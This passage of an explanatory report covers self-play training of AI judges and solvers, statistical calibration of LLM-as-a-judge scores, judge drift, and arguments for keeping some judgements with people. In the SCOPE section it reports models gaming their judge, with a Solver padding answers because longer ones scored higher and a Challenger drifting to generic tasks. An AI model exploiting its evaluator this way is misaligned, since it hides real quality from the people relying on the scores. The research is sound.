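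Researchers have extended the approach to tasks where nobody has written a test. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer explores a simulated environment, completes a task there, and saves the final state. The solver succeeds if it brings the environment to the same state. On AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, an agent trained this way completed 59.7% of the test tasks, compared with 62.7% for one trained on human-written tasks. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) helps a model with a single hard programming problem when no test for that problem is available. The model trains on related problems it invents, each with a program that generates the correct outputs. The share of correct solutions to the original problems rose by 35 percentage points, although the method didn't help when the model initially had almost no chance of solving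 the problem.

R-Zero, another 2025 system, has no outside check. It sets itself maths questions, answers each one several times, and treats the most common answer as correct. This measures how consistent the model's answers are, not whether they are correct. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell from 79% to 63% as training went on. The part of the system that writes questions is meant to find harder ones, and the most common answer to those is less likely to be correct.

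### From games to general reasoning

Supporters also argue that skills learned with perfect verdicts carry over to other tasks. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a two-player form of poker with three cards) and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on eight benchmarks, mostly in maths and science. A model that had played only Kuhn poker averaged 43.4, compared with 37.4 when the same model was instead trained to imitate expert play of the game. *SPIRAL* attributes the transfer to reasoning habits useful in both settings, such as weighing each outcome by its probability. That habit became much more common in the game transcripts during training and also appeared in the models' maths solutions.

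The result makes it more plausible that self-play can teach something general. However, the benchmarks, like those in *Absolute Zero*, measure how well a model solves problems with known answers, not how well it judges other people's work. AlphaZero's value network is an evaluator that learned to predict a game's outcome before the game ended, whereas in *Absolute Zero* the computer does the evaluating and the model learns only to set and solve puzzles. Learning to solve problems better may well make a model a better judge, since it can check other answers against its own. But GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions it could solve on its own, so the ability to solve a problem doesn't guarantee the ability to judge answers to it.

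### Open-ended tasks that the model marks itself

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, May 2026) applies self-play to tasks with no single correct answer. It starts with three copies of one small language model. The *Challenger* sets tasks, the *Solver* carries them out, and the *Judge* marks the results. Training changes the Challenger and the Solver but leaves the Judge frozen.

The Challenger receives a Wikipedia article and uses it to write a task, which may call for a long answer, a summary, a plan or a piece of creative writing. The Judge also has the article. It first applies two *quality gates*, checking that the task clearly identifies the people or things it mentions and that it relates to the article. Then it writes a rubric of at least three yes-or-no criteria, ideally based on specific facts such as dates and names. The Solver sees only the task, so it has to search for the information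 it needs. It makes eight attempts, and the Judge gives each one the score

g = Σ wₖbₖ / Σ wₖ

where bₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it does not, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. *SCOPE* sets every weight to 1, so an answer that meets three of five criteria scores 0.6.

The Challenger earns a difficulty reward, which depends on the Solver's average score ḡ:

difficulty reward = 1 − 2 |ḡ − ½|

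A task with an average of 0.5 earns the full reward, one with 0.7 earns 0.6, and one with 0 or 1 earns nothing. The Solver learns by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones, so it learns little when all eight attempts get the same score. Scores can vary most when the average is 0.5. The Solver then trains on tasks with averages between 0.2 and 0.8. The Solver's reward is g multiplied by a length factor, plus small bonuses for correct formatting and using search. The length factor is 1 for answers of up to 1,024 tokens and drops to 0.05 at 2,048.

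The Judge in *SCOPE* has an advantage over the Solver because it has the article, much as a teacher with an answer key can mark questions they might not have been able to answer. The article partly fills the role that the rules fill in chess. The Judge can use it to check whether an answer contains the right facts, but not whether the answer is insightful or well written.

Kwan and colleagues compared *SCOPE* with training on about 9,000 tasks from existing collections, using rubrics from stronger AI models. The same frozen Judge marked the answers in both cases. The scores are averages over eight open-ended benchmarks:

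| Starting model | Before training | Existing tasks | *SCOPE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

*SCOPE* did about as well as training on tasks that others had prepared. It improved all three models at creative writing, while training on the prepared tasks made two of them worse at it.

Two further experiments on Qwen3-8B show how the system can fail when safeguards are removed. Without the quality gates, the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks that had little to do with the article but still earned the Solver middling scores. By the third round, the model's average had fallen to 37.4, slightly below where it started. Without the length factor, the Solver wrote increasingly long answers because the Judge tended to score them higher. It shortened its reasoning to make room, and its average fell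 to 32.8. In both cases, results looked normal for two rounds before collapsing. The researchers had to anticipate or discover these failures and add a rule against each one, whereas a chess program needs no such additions because the rules of the game already determine who wins.

The team also tested which part of the Judge's job matters most. Using a smaller model to write the rubrics lowered the benchmark average by 2.8 points, while changing the size of the model that applied them changed it by at most 0.7. The smaller model's rubrics often left out facts from the article, so almost any answer on the right topic could satisfy them. A stronger rubric writer with four times the original's parameters added only half a point.

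These results are evidence that a fixed judge can train a better Solver, but they don't show that self-play can train a better judge, because *SCOPE*'s Judge stayed fixed throughout. Another AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, scored the open-ended benchmarks, so some of the gain could reflect biases that the two judges share. More convincing evidence of the Solver's improvement comes from seven benchmarks of short factual questions, where the scoring model mostly has to recognise a known answer. *SCOPE* never trained on such questions, yet Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 45.9 to 59.7. The Solver clearly got better at finding facts, but it is still unknown whether its essays would impress human readers.

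### Training the judge as well

Several methods do train the judge, and each needs some source of correct labels. *Self-rewarding language models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) have the weakest source. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) warn that this can reinforce the judge's biases. If the model overrates long answers, it will learn to write them, and nothing in the training loop will correct the bias. The main safeguard is what the model learned from people beforehand.

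*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) creates pairs of answers in which the better one is known in advance. A model answers a real request, then writes a similar but different request and answers that. The second answer should be a worse reply to the original request. The judge explains which answer it prefers, and the researchers train it further on only the explanations that reach the expected verdict. Without new human labels, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3-70B on RewardBench, a standard test of judges, from 75.4% to 88.3%. Making pairs this way keeps the labels mostly right, but it may teach a judge to notice answers that miss the point more than answers with subtle errors.

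Reinforcement learning can use such pairs more directly. In *J1* (Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025), the judge reasons before giving its verdict and earns a reward when the verdict matches the label. One version rewards the judge only if it is right with the answers in both orders. The labels come from known solutions for maths problems, and from deliberately altered requests for ordinary chat, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. This makes judging a verifiable task, but only on pairs whose correct order is already known.

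Training a judge to reason does not by itself remove its superficial preferences. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 150 items chosen to expose biases towards length, formatting or a confident tone. Two generative reward models, RM-R1 and Nemotron-BRRM, chose the better answer 47% and 43% of the time, slightly below chance. With a rubric, both reached 65%. General-purpose models also improved, with GPT-5.1 rising from 54% to 75%. These results support *SCOPE*'s use of rubrics, although a self-play system has to write its own.

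*J-Zero* goes furthest by training a Challenger, a Solver and a Judge together. The Judge is a reward model that learns from two kinds of answer pairs. The first kind treats the Solver's answer as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. For the second kind, the Challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The Judge learns to prefer this combined answer to the Solver's single-attempt answer. These labels do not depend on the Judge's own scores, which limits the circularity of self-rewarding.

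To check whether the labels were correct, Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better, leaving out ties. It agreed with 87.9% of the labels that favoured the Solver over the Challenger at first, and with about 66% later. For the combined answers, it agreed with 21.1% of the labels in the first round, so most of them were apparently backwards. The small model was probably not yet good enough at the individual parts for splitting the task to help. Agreement on the combined answers passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

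Training the Judge still improved the results. A Solver trained with a frozen Judge matched one trained with a learning Judge for three rounds, then stopped improving. The Solver with the learning Judge improved through all ten rounds and finished 4.4 points higher on open-ended tasks and 1.7 points higher on checkable ones. The Judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, also rose slightly, from 92.6% to 94.0%. On the hardest pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, it rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. This is the most direct evidence here that self-play can improve an evaluator outside games.

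There are reasons for caution. The Judge's developers had already trained it on a large set of preferences that people and AI systems had curated, so "zero data" in the paper's title describes only the self-play loop. AI judges scored the open-ended tests, and about two-thirds of the smaller Qwen model's gain on them came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval. On the creative-writing part of another benchmark, its win rate against a stronger model rose only from 0.9% to 2.2%. When the team used a Llama model as Challenger and Solver, the open-ended average barely rose, from 17.0 to 17.3.

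### The objection that progress follows checkability

Sceptics can accept all these results and still doubt that self-play will produce good judges of open-ended work. Their main argument is *verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei's term for the idea that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. On this view, AlphaZero succeeded because chess has a perfect verifier that takes almost no computation to run, and self-play can achieve less the further a task is from having one. Training a judge of essays would be the hardest case, because it would require a good verifier of essays, which is what the training is supposed to produce.

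Yu and colleagues surveyed studies of self-play with language models and found that most deal with verifiable tasks, which they take as a sign of verifier's law. The survey is weak evidence on its own, since researchers may choose such tasks just because progress on them is easier to measure.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the gains shrank or reversed as training continued. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, two maths models trained on their own estimated answers. The smaller one improved from 37.1 to 40.3 by the third round, and the larger one from 45.3 to 50.6. After that, the gains were small or negative, which Yu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors in the labels. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, R-Zero peaked in the second round and then declined. *SCOPE* kept improving for six rounds on Qwen3-8B, but the gains shrank from about 2 points in each of the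 first two rounds to 0.4 in the last.

One reply is that gains also shrink without self-play. Kwan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on existing tasks, and any small model has limited room to improve. Another reply is that better designs keep improving for longer. *J-Zero* was still improving in its tenth round, and *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to models that work with images, was still improving in its fifth. But ten rounds of *J-Zero* amount to 150 training steps for the Solver, compared with 700,000 for AlphaZero, though the steps are not equivalent. These runs are too short to show whether improvement would continue long enough to produce an evaluator far better than its starting point.

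It is also unclear whether using larger models would help or hurt. *SCOPE* and *J-Zero* used models with at most 8 billion parameters for the Challenger and the Solver, far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. A much stronger model might write better rubrics and make fewer labelling errors, but it would also be better at finding what its judge overlooks.

The most promising reply is to accept verifier's law and try to make more of each task checkable. *SCOPE* does this with source articles, *Explorer-Zero* with saved states, and *J-Zero* by splitting tasks into parts. This should work for much of what people want from a judge, such as catching factual errors and missing steps. It is less likely to work for judging originality or importance, because no article or saved state contains the answer. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, restores the two-player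 zero-sum form, but the judge's verdict then replaces the rules in deciding who wins.

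## The view that an AI judge is usable once calibrated against people

Supporters of calibration hold that an AI judge that makes mistakes is still usable if people know how often it errs, just as a medical test with known error rates can show how common a disease is. Comparing the judge's scores with human labels on a sample of the work (the calibration set) shows how often it makes each kind of mistake. The judge then scores everything else, and a formula corrects the result. The method assumes the human labels are correct, even though people sometimes disagree, and it cannot be used on work that people cannot label.

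The correction applies to overall figures, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. It does not show which of the judge's verdicts are wrong. It can therefore help a developer compare two chatbots, but not a student whose essay the judge has marked too low.

### Correcting the raw score

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction for medical screening tests in 1978. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI judges that label each answer correct or incorrect. Two numbers describe such a judge's errors: *sensitivity*, q₁, the share of correct answers it labels correct, and *specificity*, q₀, the share of incorrect answers it labels incorrect.

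Let θ be the true share of good answers. The judge accepts a share q₁ of the good answers and wrongly accepts a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones, so its expected raw score is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers (q₁ = 0.9) and rejects 70% of bad ones (q₀ = 0.7). If a system gives 50 good answers out of 100, the judge accepts 45 of them and 15 of the 50 bad ones, for a raw score of 60%. If a better system gives 60 good answers, the judge accepts 54 of them and 12 of the 40 bad ones, for a raw score of 66%. The raw score rises by only six points, although the system improved by ten. This judge's raw score is too high for any system that is right less than 75% of the time and too low for any system above that.

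Solving the equation for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the better system, this is (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 60%, which is the correct value. Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. The measured difference between two systems is the true difference multiplied by J, which is 0.6 here.

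The same approach works for scales with more grades. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme grades when it scored 1,000 conference papers on a six-point scale. It gave "weak accept" to about 312 papers, although the true number was 250. Correction with 200 calibration papers brought the estimate down to about 265. However, the researchers had to estimate how often the judge gave each of the six grades to papers of each true grade, which takes more labels than estimating two error rates.

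### How uncertain the corrected score is

The corrected score depends on three estimates: the raw score from n test items, the specificity from m₀ bad calibration items, and the sensitivity from m₁ good ones. Its variance is approximately

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

For the 60% system, with 1,000 test items and 100 calibration items of each kind, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.00022, 0.00034 and 0.00032. Dividing their sum by 0.6² gives a variance of about 0.0025, which makes the 95% interval about ±9.7 points before the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add.

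Without the correction, the estimate would be 66% ± 2.9 points, which looks more precise but excludes the true value. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true value, except at a few levels where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every level.

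The two calibration terms account for about 75% of the variance in the example. Extra verdicts from the judge are cheap, but even an unlimited number would only narrow the interval to ±8.4 points, while doubling the calibration set would narrow it to ±7.7.

It can also help to change the mix of good and bad items in the calibration set. If the judge is fairly accurate, the best mix is roughly

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) √[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

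When most of a system's answers are good, the judge's sensitivity affects the score more than its specificity does, so the rule assigns more labels to good items. It assigns more to bad items if the judge makes more mistakes on those. For the 60% system, the rule splits 200 labels almost evenly, into 94 bad items and 106 good ones. For a system that is right 90% of the time, it assigns 50 to bad items and 150 to good ones, and the interval narrows from ±9.7 points to ±8.4. Lee and colleagues start with about ten items of each kind to get a first estimate of the error rates. Controlling the mix requires a way to find likely good and bad items before people label them.

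People could also use the 200 labels without a judge, by labelling 200 of the system's answers and reporting the share that are good. For the 60% system, this gives an interval of ±6.8 points, narrower than the corrected judge's ±9.7. Lee and colleagues calculated that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the corrected judge can beat human labels alone, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. At 90%, the corrected judge does better for systems that are right between 17% and 83% of the time.

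None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another collection of chatbot comparisons. Newer judges may do better on Chatbot Arena too, but disagreement among the voters limits how much they can improve.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) usually gets more out of the same labels. It doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. It needs only the average gap between the judge's score and the human score on a random sample of the system's answers:

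estimate = judge's score on the test set − (judge's score − human score on the calibration set)

In a typical sample of 200 answers from the 60% system, 120 are good and 80 are bad. The judge accepts 108 of the good answers and 24 of the bad ones, or 66% of the total, which is six points more than the 60% that people accept. If the judge also accepts 66% of another 1,000 answers, subtracting those six points gives an estimate of 60%.

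A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human score on the calibration set + λ × (judge's score on the test set − judge's score on the calibration set)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels, and here it is about 0.53. Suppose people accept 64% of the calibration sample and the judge accepts 69% of it, but the judge accepts only 66% of the test set. This suggests that the sample contains too many good answers, so PPI++ lowers the human figure to 64 + 0.53 × (66 − 69), or about 62.4%.

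Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for these methods. For the 60% system, with 200 human labels and 1,000 further verdicts from the judge, the 95% intervals are:

| Method | Interval, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±9.7 |
| PPI | ±6.5 |
| PPI++ | ±5.6 |

The sensitivity and specificity method does worst because it divides by J, which magnifies every sampling error along with the score, while PPI only subtracts. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has lower variance than this method unless the judge is perfect, and that a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be when the labels are yes or no.

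The team then tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were not very accurate, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. For each comparison, the researchers used 10% of the votes for calibration, repeated this with 1,000 random splits, and calculated 90% intervals. In three of the six combinations of judge and comparison, the uncorrected interval never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide. The sensitivity and specificity intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information. The judges added almost nothing, because even the PPI++ intervals were no narrower than those from the 40 to 50 human votes alone.

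PPI can be wrong when the calibration set comes from a different system. Suppose people labelled answers from the 50% system, and a developer uses those labels to evaluate the 60% one. The judge scored the first system ten points higher than people did, but it scores the second only six points too high, at 66%. PPI subtracts ten points and gives 56%. PPI++ gives about 53%, which is further off, because it starts from the first system's human score of 50%. The sensitivity and specificity method still gives 60%, because neither error rate has changed.

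Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations that kept the share of good answers in the test set at 50% and varied the share in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed, while the sensitivity and specificity method remained unbiased. Lee and colleagues prefer the latter mainly for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

### When several systems share one calibration set

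Reusing a calibration set avoids collecting human labels for each new system, but it works only if the judge's error rates on good and bad answers are the same for every system. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and system B 65%. The judge accepts 30% of the bad answers from both. It accepts 90% of A's good answers but only 80% of B's, perhaps because B's style is unfamiliar. A's raw score is 66% and B's is 62.5%. If we correct both scores with the error rates measured on A, A gets the correct 60% but B gets 54%, so B appears six points worse than A when it is actually five points better.

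The correction makes this mistake larger, because when two systems share a calibration set, it divides the raw difference between them by J. Here a raw gap of 3.5 points in the wrong direction grows to nearly six points. If J were 0.2, it would grow to more than 17.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 717 multiple-choice biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for calibration and estimated each judge's error rates from Qwen's answers to those questions.

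Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, but Mistral Large's raw scores put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 points. Correcting those scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the gap was 22 points. The main cause was that Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's.

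Part of this difference may come from how Fiedler defined a correct answer. The reference label recorded whether the model chose the right option, but the judges evaluated its reasoning. If Gemma 3 sometimes reached the right option through incomplete reasoning, a judge that rejected that reasoning was following its instructions. Either way, error rates measured on one model did not apply to the other.

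Separate calibration sets for the two models only partly solved the problem. The sensitivity and specificity method then gave a difference near zero with Mistral Large, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals did not contain the true value.

Fiedler recommends two checks before trusting a corrected comparison. J should be reasonably high for each system, and the difference in J between systems should be small, with an interval that includes zero. The biology data clearly failed, with Mistral Large's J at 0.09 on Gemma 3 and 0.38 on Qwen.

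Passing the second check does not guarantee that shared calibration will be accurate. On maths questions, Gemma 3 was ahead of the other model by only 0.3 points, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Shared calibration still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels came within about a point of the true difference.

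The checks also cancel much of the saving from sharing calibration, because measuring J for each system requires human labels for each system. Fiedler suggests doing the checks once for a given judge and group of systems, then sharing calibration in later evaluations if J has proved stable. Even then, a new system could differ from the ones already checked.

### How many human labels a judge can save

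Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that any correction of this kind could save. They compare the variance from human labels alone with the variance when a judge helps. The ratio of the two shows how many times more human labels people would need to get the same precision without the judge. It cannot exceed

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The square, ρ², is the share of the variation in human labels that the judge's verdicts account for. An unlimited supply of verdicts can remove the uncertainty from that share, but only more human labels can reduce the rest.

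For the 60% system, ρ² is about 0.385, so the limit is about 1.6, and 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts can be worth at most 325 human labels alone. The 1,000 extra verdicts in the example make them worth about 294. The limit holds for every unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and the labels, and PPI++ reaches it as the number of verdicts grows.

The main result applies when the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system it evaluates gives good answers. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

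Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge agrees with people on 90 of the 100. The judge then makes ten mistakes, and there are ten bad answers. If all ten mistakes are bad answers it accepts, it accepts everything and provides no information. In the best case, it rejects all ten bad answers and ten good ones. Only half of its rejections are then right, so people still have to find out how many of the rejected answers were good. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels (ρ²) is 0.44 in this case, which makes each human label as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge.

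The result matters most for evaluating the newest models, which are often better than any available judge. It holds even when the judge has high agreement with people, because a judge can achieve that just by accepting nearly everything from a good system. Dorner and colleagues show that for any level of agreement below 100%, there are cases where the judge saves no labels.

High agreement with people is also weak evidence that a judge's uncorrected scores will rank systems correctly. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time could overrate one system by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without further assumptions, its ranking is reliable only for systems more than 30 points apart. In an extreme case, the judge's own answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and every system is right wherever the judge is right. Any further question a system gets right is then marked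 wrong, because the judge got it wrong, so the judge ranks the systems in reverse order of accuracy.

In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, the possible saving was nearly always below a factor of two. The clearest exception was when the strongest models of 2024 judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the saving came close to a factor of two for some chatbots but never reached it. Letting judges report their confidence instead of only yes or no increased the saving in every case, but it still did not exceed a factor of two for the strongest systems.

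Large savings are still possible in some cases. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to eight. This could happen when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, when there is enough data to train a specialised judge, or when a strong model judges a cheaper one. The last case is common because many companies use smaller models to save money. Savings are smallest for a new system that is better than its judge, and good human labels tend to be most expensive for such systems.

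Another option is to allow some bias in the estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but can remove more variance, especially when labels are scarce. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and a version that also grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. These gains are useful, but people would still have to do much of the labelling.

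### How many labels to collect

The number of human labels needed depends on how small a difference the evaluation has to detect. Measuring the 60% system to within ±3 points would take about 1,020 human labels without a judge, and about 630 using PPI++ even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Developers often want to compare models only a few points apart, so a small calibration set will rarely show which is better.

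*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb for small studies, based on simulations. The accompanying software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example falls just short of the 0.4 threshold, at 0.385.

Arawjo also found that it is risky to check a judge's agreement with people and then run significance tests on its raw scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system can look statistically significant. In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a significant difference that was entirely false.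 The remedy is to include the human labels in the test, as PPI does.

Most prediction-powered inference (PPI) methods assume that the items people judge are chosen by a fixed plan, such as random sampling. Researchers break this assumption if they look at early results and then collect more votes on the closest pairs of models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings built from votes collected this way.

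### When to recalibrate

A calibration applies to one judge, with one prompt, marking one kind of work. If the judge or its prompt changes, its error rates may change too. This is the easiest change to handle, because developers can run the new judge on items that people have already labelled. If the system being evaluated changes, prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs human labels for the new system's answers. The sensitivity and specificity method can reuse the old labels, but only after developers check that the judge's error rates still apply.

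The company that provides the judge can update the model without notice, so developers may not know that it has changed. If scores then fall, either the system being evaluated has got worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) distinguishes these cases with an *anchor set*, a group of items with fixed human labels that the judge scores again at intervals. Since the items never change, any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. The anchor set contains no new kinds of items, so it cannot show whether the judge still works well on them.

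A change in the task is harder to notice because the judge and the system may both stay the same. A judge calibrated on short factual questions may do worse when users start asking for legal advice. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this loss of agreement *judge drift*. In its experiments with two judges, repeatedly revising the judge's prompt could restore performance after the cases changed, but the best method and time to recalibrate depended on the judge and the budget. There is therefore no standard interval for recalibration, and the safest approach is to keep labelling a small sample of current work.

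*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company whose AI judge checks short texts explaining why the service recommends a title. Each week people label about 300 of these texts, with extra weight on newer titles, where problems are most likely. The team then compares the judge and each human rater with the majority label. The judge passes if it falls within the range of the human raters, so it can still pass in a week when the texts are difficult and people also disagree about them.

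The judge stayed within this range in every week of a large online trial, so its scores never triggered a recalibration. The weekly reviews still found recurring faults that the scores did not reflect, because the labelling guidelines did not cover them. When reviews find such faults, the team rewrites the guidelines and adjusts the judge to match. People may then have to relabel the old calibration items, since their labels follow the earlier guidelines.

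## The view that some judgements should stay with people

Calibration treats human verdicts as the standard and measures how far an AI judge departs from them. People who hold the fourth view think matching these verdicts is sometimes not enough. Most of them accept AI help with marking or drafting but want a person to make certain decisions. They have four independent arguments.

### Decisions that set the standard

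Some verdicts depend entirely on what people feel or decide, so an AI judge can only predict them. Whether a joke is funny depends on who laughs, and whether a town should build a library or a swimming pool depends on what its residents choose. A mathematical proof, by contrast, is valid or invalid regardless of what its judge thinks.

A prediction may be good enough for matters of taste. If a system can predict which song you would pick next, you lose little by letting it pick. Public decisions are harder to hand over. Even if an AI system could predict every election result exactly, most people would want to vote, because an election also gives the winner the right to govern. The same applies to how severely courts should punish a crime or what schools should reward in an essay, since whoever decides these questions is partly setting the standard.

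People also change their minds while deciding. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, described in a 2025 legal journal article on AI judging, written with the law professor Rapoport, often expecting to rule one way and then ruling the other after hearing the evidence and arguments. An AI judge could hear the same arguments, but to predict a public decision it would have to guess how a debate that never took place would have changed people's views.

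### Reasons and responsibility

A student who fails an exam has to live with the result. Supporters of human judging argue that the student deserves reasons, which make it possible to learn from the decision or contest it, and that someone should have to answer for a mistake. An AI judge can write reasons at any length, but they may not be what produced its verdict. The law professor Eric Posner called this an obstacle to AI judges in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School describes in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

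Human judges also give poor reasons. In the same lecture, Posner pointed to a gap between how judges justify their decisions in public and how they reach them, so people don't clearly meet a requirement to give honest reasons either. Language models may reproduce this gap because they learn law largely from the public justifications.

Responsibility is a stronger reason to keep some judgements with people. A higher court can overturn a judge's decision, other people can criticise the judge by name, and serious misconduct can end the judge's career. A model faces nothing comparable. But someone can be responsible for a verdict without having made it, as a manufacturer is responsible for parts that its machines produce. A school could use an AI marker and still be responsible for every mark. So the argument shows that a person or institution must take responsibility for each verdict and have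 the power to change it, but not that a person must do the judging.

### Disagreement that an average hides

Developers often test an AI judge against the majority label or the average human score. Averaging brings the result closer to the truth if people differ because of random error, but if they differ because they value different things, it hides a view that may be just as reasonable.

Suppose 60 out of 100 people find a joke about a religious group acceptable, and the 40 who do not include most members of that group. An AI judge that always reproduces the majority label, "acceptable", gets a perfect score even though 40% of people disagree with it. Over 1,000 similar jokes, it would never side with the minority, while human moderators drawn at random from the same population would do so about 400 times.

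The same problem arises in criminal sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence. Lower variation is an improvement if the judges differed by chance, because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is on duty. But if some judges cared more about rehabilitation and others about deterrence, the average is a compromise between two defensible positions and no more correct than either.

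Asking each judge to decide the same case twice would help separate these explanations. Differences between one judge's two answers are mostly due to chance, while stable differences between judges may reflect values.

An AI judge could report the disagreement, for example that people split 60 to 40, or developers could train several judges on the views of different groups. Someone would still have to decide which view should prevail, and according to the first argument, people should make public decisions of this kind.

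### Losing the skill to judge

All the calibration methods need human labels, and the people best able to provide them are usually those who judge work as part of their job, such as teachers who mark and researchers who review. If AI judges take over the routine cases, fewer people will learn to judge well, and experts will get out of practice. People would then depend more on AI judges and be less able to notice the judges' mistakes.

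Some evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

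Human labels can also stop being independent of AI. A person who sees the AI's verdict first may copy it, which raises agreement whether or not the AI is right. People may use AI when told not to, as some ICML reviewers did, so labels collected as "human" may be partly AI-made.

A modest amount of regular human judging would answer much of this argument. A school could have teachers mark a random tenth of its essays without AI, which would keep them in practice and provide fresh labels. But the school would have to keep paying for this even after the AI marker had seemed to work well for years.

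### A language model and 31 federal judges

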